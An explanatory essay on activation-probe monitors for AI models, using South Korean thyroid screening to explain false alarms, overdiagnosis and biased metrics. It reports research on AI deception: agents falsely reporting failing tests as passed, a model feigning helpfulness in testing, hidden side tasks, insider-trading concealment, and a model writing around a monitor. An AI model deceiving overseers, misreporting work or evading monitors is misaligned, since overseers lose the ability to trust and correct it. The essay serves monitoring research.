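# Early flags on AI internal states and the risk of overdiagnosis

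## What activation monitors do and what cancer screening learned

An activation monitor is a program that tracks an AI model's internal numbers while the model works and raises an alarm when they match a pattern the monitor's builders associate with trouble. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are interested in these monitors because the alarm can come before anything has gone wrong in what the model writes or does. Doctors screen people who feel well with a similar hope of finding disease early and treating it before it does damage. Screening sometimes saves lives, but in other cases it has multiplied diagnoses and operations with little visible effect on deaths. Epidemiologists have worked out why the results looked so good anyway.

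### From activations to a flag

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how each layer takes the vector at a given position, uses information from other positions to compute an update, and adds that update to the vector. The vector after any layer is therefore the original plus all the updates so far. These intermediate vectors are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a thousand-token answer produces about 80,000 activations, each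 thousands of numbers long.

Nobody can make sense of that by eye. A probe is a small classifier that picks out one property from the activations, and the simplest kind is linear. It takes the vector h at one layer and one token, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

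Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. A total of −2 gives a score of 0.12, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives 0.95. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both sets, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the first set scores high and the second low. Linguistic researchers popularised the method about a decade ago to test whether a classifier could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations.

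One score per token still has to become one score per run, a run being a single execution of the model on a task from start to finish. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried six ways of doing this. Their probes detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, from the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Using only the last token worked badly. Averages over all tokens, either plain or weighted, worked best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on the whole of it. (A monitor that is supposed to interrupt a run cannot wait for the whole of it, of course, and has to recompute its score as the tokens arrive.)

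The last component is a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag when the score crosses it. A lower threshold catches more of the runs that matter but also flags more of those that don't, so monitors that use the same probe can differ in how often they raise flags.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs of an AI agent. In 1,000 of them, the model is in the target state, the internal condition the monitor is meant to detect, such as an intention to deceive the user. Suppose also that 200 of those 1,000 runs would end in harm without intervention, and that harm occurs only when the model is in the target state. These proportions are invented, but the monitor's accuracy comes from McKenzie and colleagues, whose best probe, at a strict threshold, caught 43% of the cases it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The table is calculated on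 the assumption that the monitor catches harmful and harmless cases of the state at the same rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State present, harm would follow | 86 | 114 | 200 |
| State present, no harm would follow | 344 | 456 | 800 |
| State absent | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,420 | 98,580 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of runs with the target state that the monitor flags, here 430 out of 1,000, or 43%. The false-positive rate is the share of runs without the state that it flags, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged runs that end in harm if nobody intervenes, here 86 out of 1,420, or about 6%. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. AUROC does not depend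 on any threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to performance at the threshold actually used. The same kind of probe that caught 43% in the strict test had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets.

The positive predictive value is so low, despite a false-positive rate of only 1%, mostly because the state is rare. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. On a balanced set, these rates give 43 correct flags for every wrong one. In the table, the same probe gives more than two wrong flags for every correct one.

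Rarity only partly explains why so few flagged runs would have ended in harm. Without the 990 false positives, the monitor would still flag 430 runs, of which 86 (20%) would have ended in harm. A more accurate probe cannot raise that share unless it also learns to tell the first row of the table from the second, and training a probe to detect the state does not reward that distinction.

### Why developers want the flag early

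Once an agent has deleted a database or sent the money, an alarm helps only with the clean-up. Before then, the developer can stop the run, pass it to a person, or steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations as it works. A monitor that checks only outputs may find no evidence until the damage is under way, or none at all if the model conceals what it is doing. Barez and colleagues list intentions hidden from outputs among the problems that call for examining a model's internals. They add that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to check whether it is a false alarm.

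Probes also need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. McKenzie and colleagues put the computational saving at about six orders of magnitude compared with using a second, medium-sized language model to judge the conversation. A developer can therefore check every run, including the vast majority that nobody had any reason to suspect. In medicine, testing people who have no symptoms is called screening, and its history shows what happens when a test is cheap and the equipment is already available.

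### Thyroid screening in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea began a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and many offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014), a short article in the New England Journal of Medicine, made the outcome widely known. *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, an ASCO Post piece that quotes the article and interviews Welch, reports that the rate of diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate stayed flat. Virtually all the tumours that screening found were papillary thyroid cancers, most of which never cause symptoms.

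The number of new thyroid cancer diagnoses changed far more than the number of deaths. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports 15,943 new cases among adults in 2006, 44,174 in 2012 and 25,165 in 2015, and 322, 358 and 331 deaths in those years. About 93% of the people with a new diagnosis had surgery. In 2012, 6,937 patients needed care for damaged parathyroid glands or paralysed vocal cords more than a month after their operation.

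A flat death rate does not rule out that the disease was really becoming more common, because earlier treatment could have prevented just enough deaths to hide the rise. In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 and 2008. Incidence rose 6.4-fold over the period, and tumours smaller than 20 mm, found mainly by screening, accounted for 94.4% of the increase. The median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Tumours of 30 mm or more that were found through symptoms did not increase significantly, which makes a real epidemic unlikely.

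Kang and colleagues also found that by 2014, 26% of the richest fifth of Koreans had undergone thyroid screening in the previous two years, compared with 12% of the poorest fifth. The richest fifth had far more thyroid cancer (148 cases per 100,000 in 2012, compared with 85), but the poorest fifth died of it slightly more often. The researchers used lung cancer and stroke as comparisons because overdiagnosis is less likely there. People with high incomes, by contrast, were less likely both to get these diseases and to die of them.

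The death rate was not strictly flat. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, adjusted for the ageing of the population and found that the rate rose from 1985 to 2002 and has fallen steadily since. Screening may explain some of the fall, but the timing fits poorly. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, found that the death rate began to fall in 2002 in men and 2004 in women, before most of the extra diagnoses. It also kept falling after diagnoses had dropped. Any benefit from screening would also be small compared with the number of extra diagnoses. Even if screening had prevented one death for every one that still occurred in 2012, it would have saved 358 lives in a year with about 28,000 more diagnoses than in 2006.

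Thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea fell after 2012. Oh and colleagues think new guidelines started the fall. From 2010, these advised Korean doctors against taking needle samples from nodules under half a centimetre unless there were other signs of malignancy. The public argument about overdiagnosis in 2014 probably sped up the fall. The researchers also think years of scanning may have depleted the pool of undetected tumours. Diagnoses have since risen again. Park, Jung and colleagues report in *Cancer Statistics in Korea* that thyroid cancer has been the country's most common cancer again since 2019. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, count 35,440 new cases for 2023, about ten times the number in 1999.

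Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, worry that cutting back on diagnosis may have led to more deaths. They followed 434,228 patients and grouped them by year of diagnosis. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years fell from 1.94 in the 2005 group to 0.76 in the 2013 group, then rose to 2.70 in the 2018 group. Some of this change must come from differences in who was diagnosed. If scanning adds thousands of people with harmless tumours to the list of patients, the death rate among patients falls even though nobody lives longer, and when scanning slows the rate rises again. But this probably can't explain the whole rise, because incidence fell by a little under half and then held steady, while the death rate among patients more than tripled. The later groups also had much shorter follow-up,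 which gives more weight to people who were already very ill at diagnosis. It is still unclear whether doctors have started to miss dangerous cases.

### What the Korean figures would look like in a model

Thyroid cancer patients in South Korea now have a five-year relative survival of 100%, meaning they are as likely to be alive five years after diagnosis as other people of their age and sex. Epidemiologists describe three ways such a figure can overstate the benefit of early detection. Lead-time bias is the apparent gain in survival from measuring it from an earlier diagnosis, even when the patient dies on the same day as they would have otherwise. Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer than fast-growing ones, so scans find a disproportionate number of mild cases. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient.

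All of them have plausible counterparts in a monitor that flags AI models. In the table above, overdiagnosis corresponds to the 344 flagged runs in which the monitor was right about the model's internal state but no harm would have followed. Whether real monitors produce many such flags is an empirical question, and the Korean case suggests it could be hard to answer. Researchers there could see that something was wrong because South Korea records deaths from thyroid cancer whether or not the person was screened. It was much harder to tell which patients had been overdiagnosed, because nearly everyone with a diagnosis had surgery and few tumours were left untreated. A developer who stops every flagged run has the same problem, and may have no equivalent of the death records. If early flags on AI models followed the Korean pattern, with more and more alarms and about as much harm as before,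 the developer might not be able to tell.

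## Say what the flag claims and what would count as harm

Without anything like South Korea's death records, the developer of a monitor has to choose four things before measuring anything: the target state, the harm they expect to follow from it, the horizon (how long researchers follow a flagged run before they call it harmless), and the conditions in which the model will work.

The developer of a coding agent that works unsupervised overnight might write that a flag means the model intends to mislead the user about the state of its work and, unless somebody steps in, will report a failing test as passed. The horizon is when the agent submits its final report. The conditions are that the agent can edit code and run tests, and that nobody reads its output before morning.

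*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) bases its method for auditing monitors on statements like this one. Gao's version has eight fields, including the target, the moment when the monitor's score is read, and the unit on which an alarm imposes a burden. Changing any field changes the quantity that the study estimates, so a good result for one claim does not support a similar claim without an extra assumption. Gao filled in the fields for four monitors. One flags high-stakes requests, and the others predict whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output, and whether a web agent will fail at its task. None of these targets is a hidden state of the model. If a monitor predicts a refusal that never comes, the prediction is wrong. Overdiagnosis is possible only if the monitor detects something, such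 as an intention, that exists before the harm and can exist without it.

### How the horizon changes the answer

Medicine has two ideas of a harmless disease. According to *Screening and overdiagnosis* (2015), overdiagnosis originally meant finding a disease that was harmless by nature, and later came to include any disease that would have caused no symptoms in the patient's lifetime. In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026) estimated the two separately for breast cancer screening in Slovenia. They estimated that 33% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed, made up of 30% that would never have progressed and 3% in women who would have died of something else first.

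The coding agent can turn out to be harmless in two ways. The model may drop its intention to mislead, or the test may start passing, which leaves nothing to lie about. Or the run may end before the intention leads to harm, as it would have in a longer task. Harm also depends on how the agent is used. If a colleague checks every report against the test logs, a false report does little damage, so a flag that would have been a true warning on an unattended run is an overdiagnosis.

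Researchers who stop watching too early will count too many flags as overdiagnosed. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, simulated a screening programme that found cancers earlier but included no cancers that would never have caused symptoms. After 20 years, the screened population aged 50 to 69 still had 37% more diagnosed cancers than an unscreened one. The excess nearly disappeared only after 30 years, and only when the count included women up to ten years past the screening age. Real trials show a similar trend. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, reports that a European trial of prostate cancer screening showed 47 overdiagnosed men for every death prevented after nine years, 37 after eleven and 27 after thirteen.

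The time horizon can also determine whether a flag counts as a false positive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that raised five false positives during model training. In each case, misaligned behaviour had not yet reached the 6% danger line at the flagged checkpoint. It first crossed that line later in the same run, so over the whole run the flags look more like early warnings.

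### Four kinds of flag

Once the developer has fixed the claim, researchers can let a flagged run finish and sort the flag into one of four kinds.

| Kind of flag | Target state | What happens if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Absent | Usually nothing; any harm has another cause |
| Overdiagnosed flag | Present | No harm within the horizon |
| True early warning | Present | Harm begins after the flag |
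| Late detection | Usually present | Harm had already begun before the flag |

A flag is overdiagnosed if the target state is present but would not have led to the named harm, within the horizon and under the stated conditions, if nobody had intervened. A second, more accurate test can correct a false positive but not an overdiagnosed flag, because it would detect the same state again.

Late detection needs its own row because common metrics don't show it. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) define the onset of a failure as its first token and count an alarm as a warning only if it comes before that. They studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and stay there until the token budget runs out. A probe that fired only once the loop was visible could have the same AUROC as one that fired well before it. Even for a failure this obvious, placing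 the onset takes some judgement. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the failures that a language model had labelled, but accepted its placement of the onset in only 74% to 92% of those cases.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent lets 100,000 unattended runs finish, and 1,000 of them end with a false report. The monitor flagged 600 of those in time. It also flagged 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless runs. (These figures are invented and leave out late detections.) The positive predictive value is 600 out of 5,550, or 10.8%. Auditors then examine the flagged runs for signs that the model intended to mislead the user. They find the intention in all 600 harmful runs and in 1,980 of the 4,950 harmless ones.

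| Flagged runs | Intention present | Intention absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report follows | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| No false report | 1,980 | 2,970 | 4,950 |
| Total | 2,580 | 2,970 | 5,550 |

There are 2,970 false positives and 1,980 overdiagnosed flags. Even without the false positives, the positive predictive value would be only 23%. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) describes a similar gap in medicine, where evaluators usually check whether a test detects a disease but not whether it detects the clinically important stages.

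The overdiagnosis rate depends on the denominator the developer chooses, as Brodersen warns for cancer. The 1,980 overdiagnosed flags are 77% of the correctly detected states, 36% of all flags and 2% of all runs, and there are 3.3 of them for every true early warning. The 77% is the best measure of how often a correctly detected state turns out to be harmless, while the 36% is more useful for estimating the workload.

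### Overtreatment and wider definitions

Overtreatment differs from overdiagnosis in that it concerns how people respond to a test's finding rather than the finding itself. Brodersen counts as overtreatment both treating a condition that would never have done harm and giving a treatment that does not work. A developer can therefore overtreat a true early warning, for example by steering the model in a way that leaves the false report unchanged. A developer can also overdiagnose without overtreating, by logging the flag and letting the run continue.

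Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015) draw the line elsewhere. In *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, they object that people use the word for almost any excess of medicine, and they want to limit it to a diagnosis that brings the person no net benefit. Whether a diagnosis brings a benefit depends partly on the treatment, so under their definition all 600 true early warnings would become overdiagnosis if the developer had no useful response to them. Brodersen's definition suits monitors better because it depends only on what the condition would have done. It lets researchers judge the flag separately from the response, which needs its own experiment.

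Widening a definition creates cases without any new test. Carter and colleagues give the example of high blood pressure, where the threshold has fallen from 160/100 to 140/90 mmHg. Some researchers regard this as a second form of overdiagnosis. Hofmann, Reid and colleagues point out in *Authors’ reply to Grundtvig Gram et al* (2021) that Brodersen and his co-authors separated "overdetection" from "overdefinition" in 2018, and that this closely matches the distinction Rogers and Mintzker drew in 2016 between "maldetection" and "misclassification". Roughly, the first term in each pair means finding harmless cases of an accepted disease, and the second means moving the boundary of the disease.

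Broadening the definition of the target state can change a monitor's record without changing its flags. Suppose the developer decides that merely considering a misleading report counts as the target state, and 1,000 of the 2,970 false positives fit the new description. The share of flags that correctly identify the state rises from 46% to 65%, and the overdiagnosed share of detected states rises from 77% to 83%. The positive predictive value for harm stays at 10.8%. A developer who reported only the first of these changes would seem to have improved the monitor. In medicine, Moynihan and colleagues found that changes to disease definitions typically involve no assessment of the overdiagnosis they might cause.

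### Runs without a fixed fate

A language model usually samples its tokens partly at random, so a run that has just triggered a flag can still end in several ways. Calling that particular flag overdiagnosed seems wrong, because it implies that the run was bound to end well.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured how open the ending is. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception pays, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They cut the model's written reasoning after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings. The share often stayed flat for a long stretch and then changed abruptly. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces contained a sentence that raised it by more than 30 percentage points, and the first such sentence came, on average, a little past the middle.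 Models also turned back. Between 21% and 71% of the honest traces contained a sentence that lowered the share by more than 30 points. (These are not rates for ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces.)

So the objection is right about single flags. It does not rule out counting over many of them. If pᵢ is the probability of harm at the moment of flag i, then

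expected number of overdiagnosed flags = Σ (1 − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the flags on which the target state is present. In the example, the 2,580 correct detections led to harm 23% of the time. If each had exactly that probability, independently of the others, and the developer could replay them all from the moment of the flag, the number of harmless endings would usually fall between about 1,940 and 2,020.

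The same total could come from 600 runs that were certain to do harm and 1,980 that were certain not to. That would be much better for the developer, because the two groups would already differ when the flag was raised, and a probe might be trained to detect the difference. If every run instead had a 23% chance of doing harm, no monitor could give a more accurate prediction at that moment, and the developer would have to wait for a later sign or act on the 23% estimate.

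Doctors cannot settle individual cases either. Brodersen writes that neither doctor nor patient can be certain that a given diagnosis was an overdiagnosis, and that for bodily diseases the answer comes only at the end of the patient's life. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025) adds that harmless and progressive conditions look the same when diagnosed early, so doctors manage them alike. A developer can at least restore a flagged run and continue it many times.

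### Whether a harmless bad state is a fault

Many people would say that a model that intends to mislead its user is already faulty, even if it never sends the false report. To them, calling the flag an overdiagnosis may sound like an excuse.

Philosophers of medicine have the same disagreement about abnormalities without symptoms. Amoretti and Lalumera (2021), in *The concept of disease in the time of COVID-19*, ask whether people who feel well but test positive on a hypothetical perfect test for the virus have a disease. On Christopher Boorse's theory they do, because a disease is an internal state that impairs normal function. Whether to treat them as sick is a separate question that depends on values. Jerome Wakefield requires both a dysfunction and harm by the standards of the person's own society, so on his account they probably do not have a disease. For Danner Clouser, Charles Culver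 and Bernard Gert, harm or a significantly increased risk of harm is enough, so an infected elderly person without symptoms would have a disease, but an infected young person who is otherwise healthy would not.

Applied to the coding agent, Boorse's view makes all 2,580 detected intentions faults. Wakefield's view comes closer to counting only the 600 that ended in a false report. The risk-based view seems the most practical for a developer, since it does not require knowing how a run will end. Runs with a detected intention ended in harm 23% of the time, compared with 1% of all runs, which is surely enough to deserve attention. But the increased risk doesn't eliminate overdiagnosis, because most of the detected intentions did not end in harm.

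A developer may decide that the intention itself is the target, for a good reason that has no real parallel in medicine. Every run uses the same trained model, so an intention that forms in one run is evidence about all the others. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention that a model might feign helpfulness during testing and turn against its developers only after deployment. The test run would end without harm. If the horizon for counting harm ended there too, the flag would count as overdiagnosis, even though it might be a crucial warning about what the model would do once deployed.

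If the target is the state itself, no case is overdiagnosed, by definition, and the monitor is right in 2,580 of 5,550 cases, or 46%. The flags then no longer support a claim of early warning, because the target is not a later failure. They support the conclusion that the model forms deceptive intentions, which may be grounds for investigating or retraining it, but they do not show that stopping the flagged runs prevents harm. Either target is legitimate if the developer chooses it in advance. Gao rules out changing the target after the experiment to get a stronger result, which here would raise the figure from 10.8% to 46%.

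Doctors face a similar choice of words with Alzheimer's disease. *An analytic framework for conceptualisations of disease* (2020) considers people who have the characteristic biomarkers but no symptoms. If disease is defined biologically, it can make sense to diagnose them with Alzheimer's, but if it requires suffering or some other bad effect, it makes more sense to say only that they have the biomarkers. A developer could use the same caution and report "signs of an intention to mislead" instead of "a deceptive model".

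### Labelling an intention to deceive

The auditors in the example found the intention in 2,580 runs, but it is unclear how real auditors would do that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Labelling it therefore requires knowing what the model believes and wants, both of which are uncertain.

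Some apparently strategic behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks more likely. They discuss the same ambiguity in a language model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. That could be a plan to get past the monitor or just a habit of writing about those applicants more critically, and the summaries alone don't show which.

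Role-play is harder to interpret, because researchers often elicit deception by giving the model a role. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager that traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not establish that the model originated an intent to deceive, since the prompt supplied both the role and the objective, and random sampling also affected the outcome. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a test of model honesty, resembled prompts they would get in real use. Most of the models judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one MASK prompt as if writing fiction, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice as it lied to the President.

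A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false statements were honest mistakes.

No available workaround removes the problem. Auditors can look for an explicit plan in the model's written reasoning, which is usually clear evidence when it exists, but this method labels a deception as honest whenever the plan is unwritten. They can look for statements the model knows to be false, but they still have to establish what it knows. Merrill and Srivastava avoid judging intentions by defining deception separately for each situation. In their card game, a claim is deceptive if it does not match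 the cards played. In their maze, any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide that misread the map would get the same label as one that lengthened the route to raise its fee. Such labels record the harm better than they record the model's internal state.

Intentions would be easier to identify if they left a recognisable trace. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) predicts that a strategically deceptive model should represent the other party's beliefs and the value of misleading them, while a model that has only learned a habit such as flattery need not. But researchers lack the reliably labelled examples they would need to confirm this.

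If stricter auditors decided that half of the 1,980 harmless intentions were only role-play, the overdiagnosed share of detected states would fall from 77% to 62%. Under the wider definition considered earlier, it was 83%. But the positive predictive value for harm would be 10.8% in every case, because auditors can check a report against the test logs without knowing what the model intended.

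## Check that the monitor reads the model's state and not its situation

A monitor can predict harm without detecting anything about the model's intentions. Suppose the coding agent sends most of its false reports on a few tasks whose tests are almost impossible to pass. A probe that had only learned to recognise those tasks would have a good AUROC. If the agent attempted one of them ten times and sent three false reports, the probe would flag all ten runs. If the agent was trying honestly in the other seven, those flags are false positives, but anyone who assumed that the probe had detected an intention to mislead would count them as overdiagnosis. A probe can also rely on a dangerous topic or the signs of a test scenario, so researchers have to rule out such shortcuts before they can estimate overdiagnosis.

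### What activations can add to text

An obvious check is to compare the monitor with one that reads only text. In theory the best text monitor should never lose, because for a given model the text determines the activations. If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens the model has processed so far and hₜ is its activations at token t, then

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ),

where f is the model's fixed computation. For any later outcome Y, it follows that

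I(Y; hₜ) ≤ I(Y; x₁, …, xₜ),

where I(Y; Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality: processing can lose information but cannot create it.

Processing can make information much easier to read, though. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. A language model has already done a lot of work on a text by the time a probe reads its activations. A separate text monitor has to do its own work, and it may predict poorly how the monitored model reacts to the text. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues take so little compute to run because they reuse the model's work. The best text monitor was still more sensitive. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while the best probe caught 43%.

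The inequality holds only if both monitors have the same information at the same moment. The text monitor must have access to everything the model has processed up to that point, including its instructions and any hidden reasoning. It must also be told which model it is monitoring, since two models can produce the same sentence for different reasons.

### How probes compare with text monitors

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run. The researchers showed four open models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, adding a hint about which answer the user wanted. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors read the activations the model computed while answering.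 Others read the activations the same model computed while processing an altered copy of the conversation, which the researchers had paraphrased, packed into a single message or placed after an extra instruction.

The monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original states, depending on the model, and 0.95 to 0.97 with the single-message copy. Across all the experiments, monitors using the original states scored at most 0.014 higher than those using the best altered version, so a developer could have recovered most of the signal by running the text through the model again. The original states helped more in conversations where a light paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. All the monitors did worse on these conversations, which makes sense, because the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do there. Oldfield and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026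 in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently beat text-only predictors.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares ways of predicting, from a model's written reasoning, whether its final answer will be safe. A linear probe on the activations did significantly better than every text-based method, including review by humans and by highly capable language models.

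Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model makes a statement it believes to be false. They tested the probes on agents that had a hidden side task as well as the user's task. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors.

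These small leads may not come from the activations themselves. The agents had instructions to carry out the side task, while the text monitors had access to neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. But the test included some protection against shortcuts. It counted an agent's steps before starting the side task as negatives, so a probe that only detected the instruction would have raised false alarms on them.

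Their other experiment is harder to explain by the models' situation alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so one model lied and the other told the truth. Without the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor could not identify the lie from the text. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the two models have different weights. The probe is also unlikely to have simply learned to tell these two models apart, because the researchers had trained it mainly on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript.

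Training data can also make a comparison unfair. In a shorter account of the high-stakes study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 256 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to above 0.97, higher than any text monitor's. But they did not fine-tune the text monitors on the same examples.

### Probes that react to single words

The high-stakes probe is supposed to read the situation, because the stakes are a property of the conversation, but its mistakes suggest that it sometimes responds to individual words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote prompts to trick it. In one, a user had gone out through the emergency exit to pick up a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but when the researchers deleted the word "emergency", it classified it as low-stakes.

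The probe also scored some prompts too low. Its score sometimes dropped when a prompt joked about a serious subject or used ethical-sounding language, as in one that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people could score lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Before training, the researchers had tried to prevent such errors by removing examples that a simple classifier could sort by counting words, but this evidently did not remove every shortcut.

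Single words cause more trouble for a monitor that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that such monitors raised false alarms when experts discussed biology or chemistry for harmless reasons. Adding more harmless expert text to the training data had not solved the problem, so the researchers trained the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens to keep one suspicious word from deciding the result. They also penalised sudden score spikes in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more of the harmful conversations than strong earlier probes.

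### Failed and successful runs of the same task

Researchers can hold a task's difficulty constant, though they can't delete it as they could a word. They can have the same model attempt the same task many times, then check whether the monitor scores the failed runs higher than the successful ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one of them nine times out of ten and the other only once in ten. Suppose a predictor scores each run using only its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, 81 pair a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy task, and the predictor ranks these correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half correct. The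 predictor gets the one remaining pair wrong. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it cannot distinguish a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-task AUROC),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. A score based only on the task always has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. If researchers collect one run per task, λ is 0, and the pooled figure contains no direct test of whether the monitor can tell a good run from a bad one. Repeating the tasks hardly changes the pooled figure. In the agent data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, λ was below 0.0007.

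Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, made a similar comparison for seven models that each attempted the same 500 software issues once. The table shows results from all three studies.

| Basis of the score | Study | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task for that model | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First five turns of the agent's run | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 0.686 | 0.543 |
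| Share of other models that fail the issue | Shi and Assunção | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Text of the agent's run up to step 20 | Shi and Assunção | 0.630 | 0.610 |
| Activations at the fourth token of a maths solution | Bulut | 0.849 | 0.496 |

Activations did no better than text in the agent study. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two open models at several points in the first ten turns, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The same activations predicted almost perfectly which software repository the agent was working on. A weak signal may still exist, but the data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more for one of the models. In a fixed set of runs by weaker models, predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour improved from an AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

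The 0.610 in the table, which looks like an exception, comes from Shi and Assunção's comparison of different models' runs on the same issue. Knowing only which model was running gave an AUROC of 0.724. The text-based predictor had apparently learned to recognise weak models, since it ranked pairs correctly 69% of the time when the weaker model had failed but only 42% when the stronger one had. It added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for the issue and the model, so a fair test has to hold both constant.

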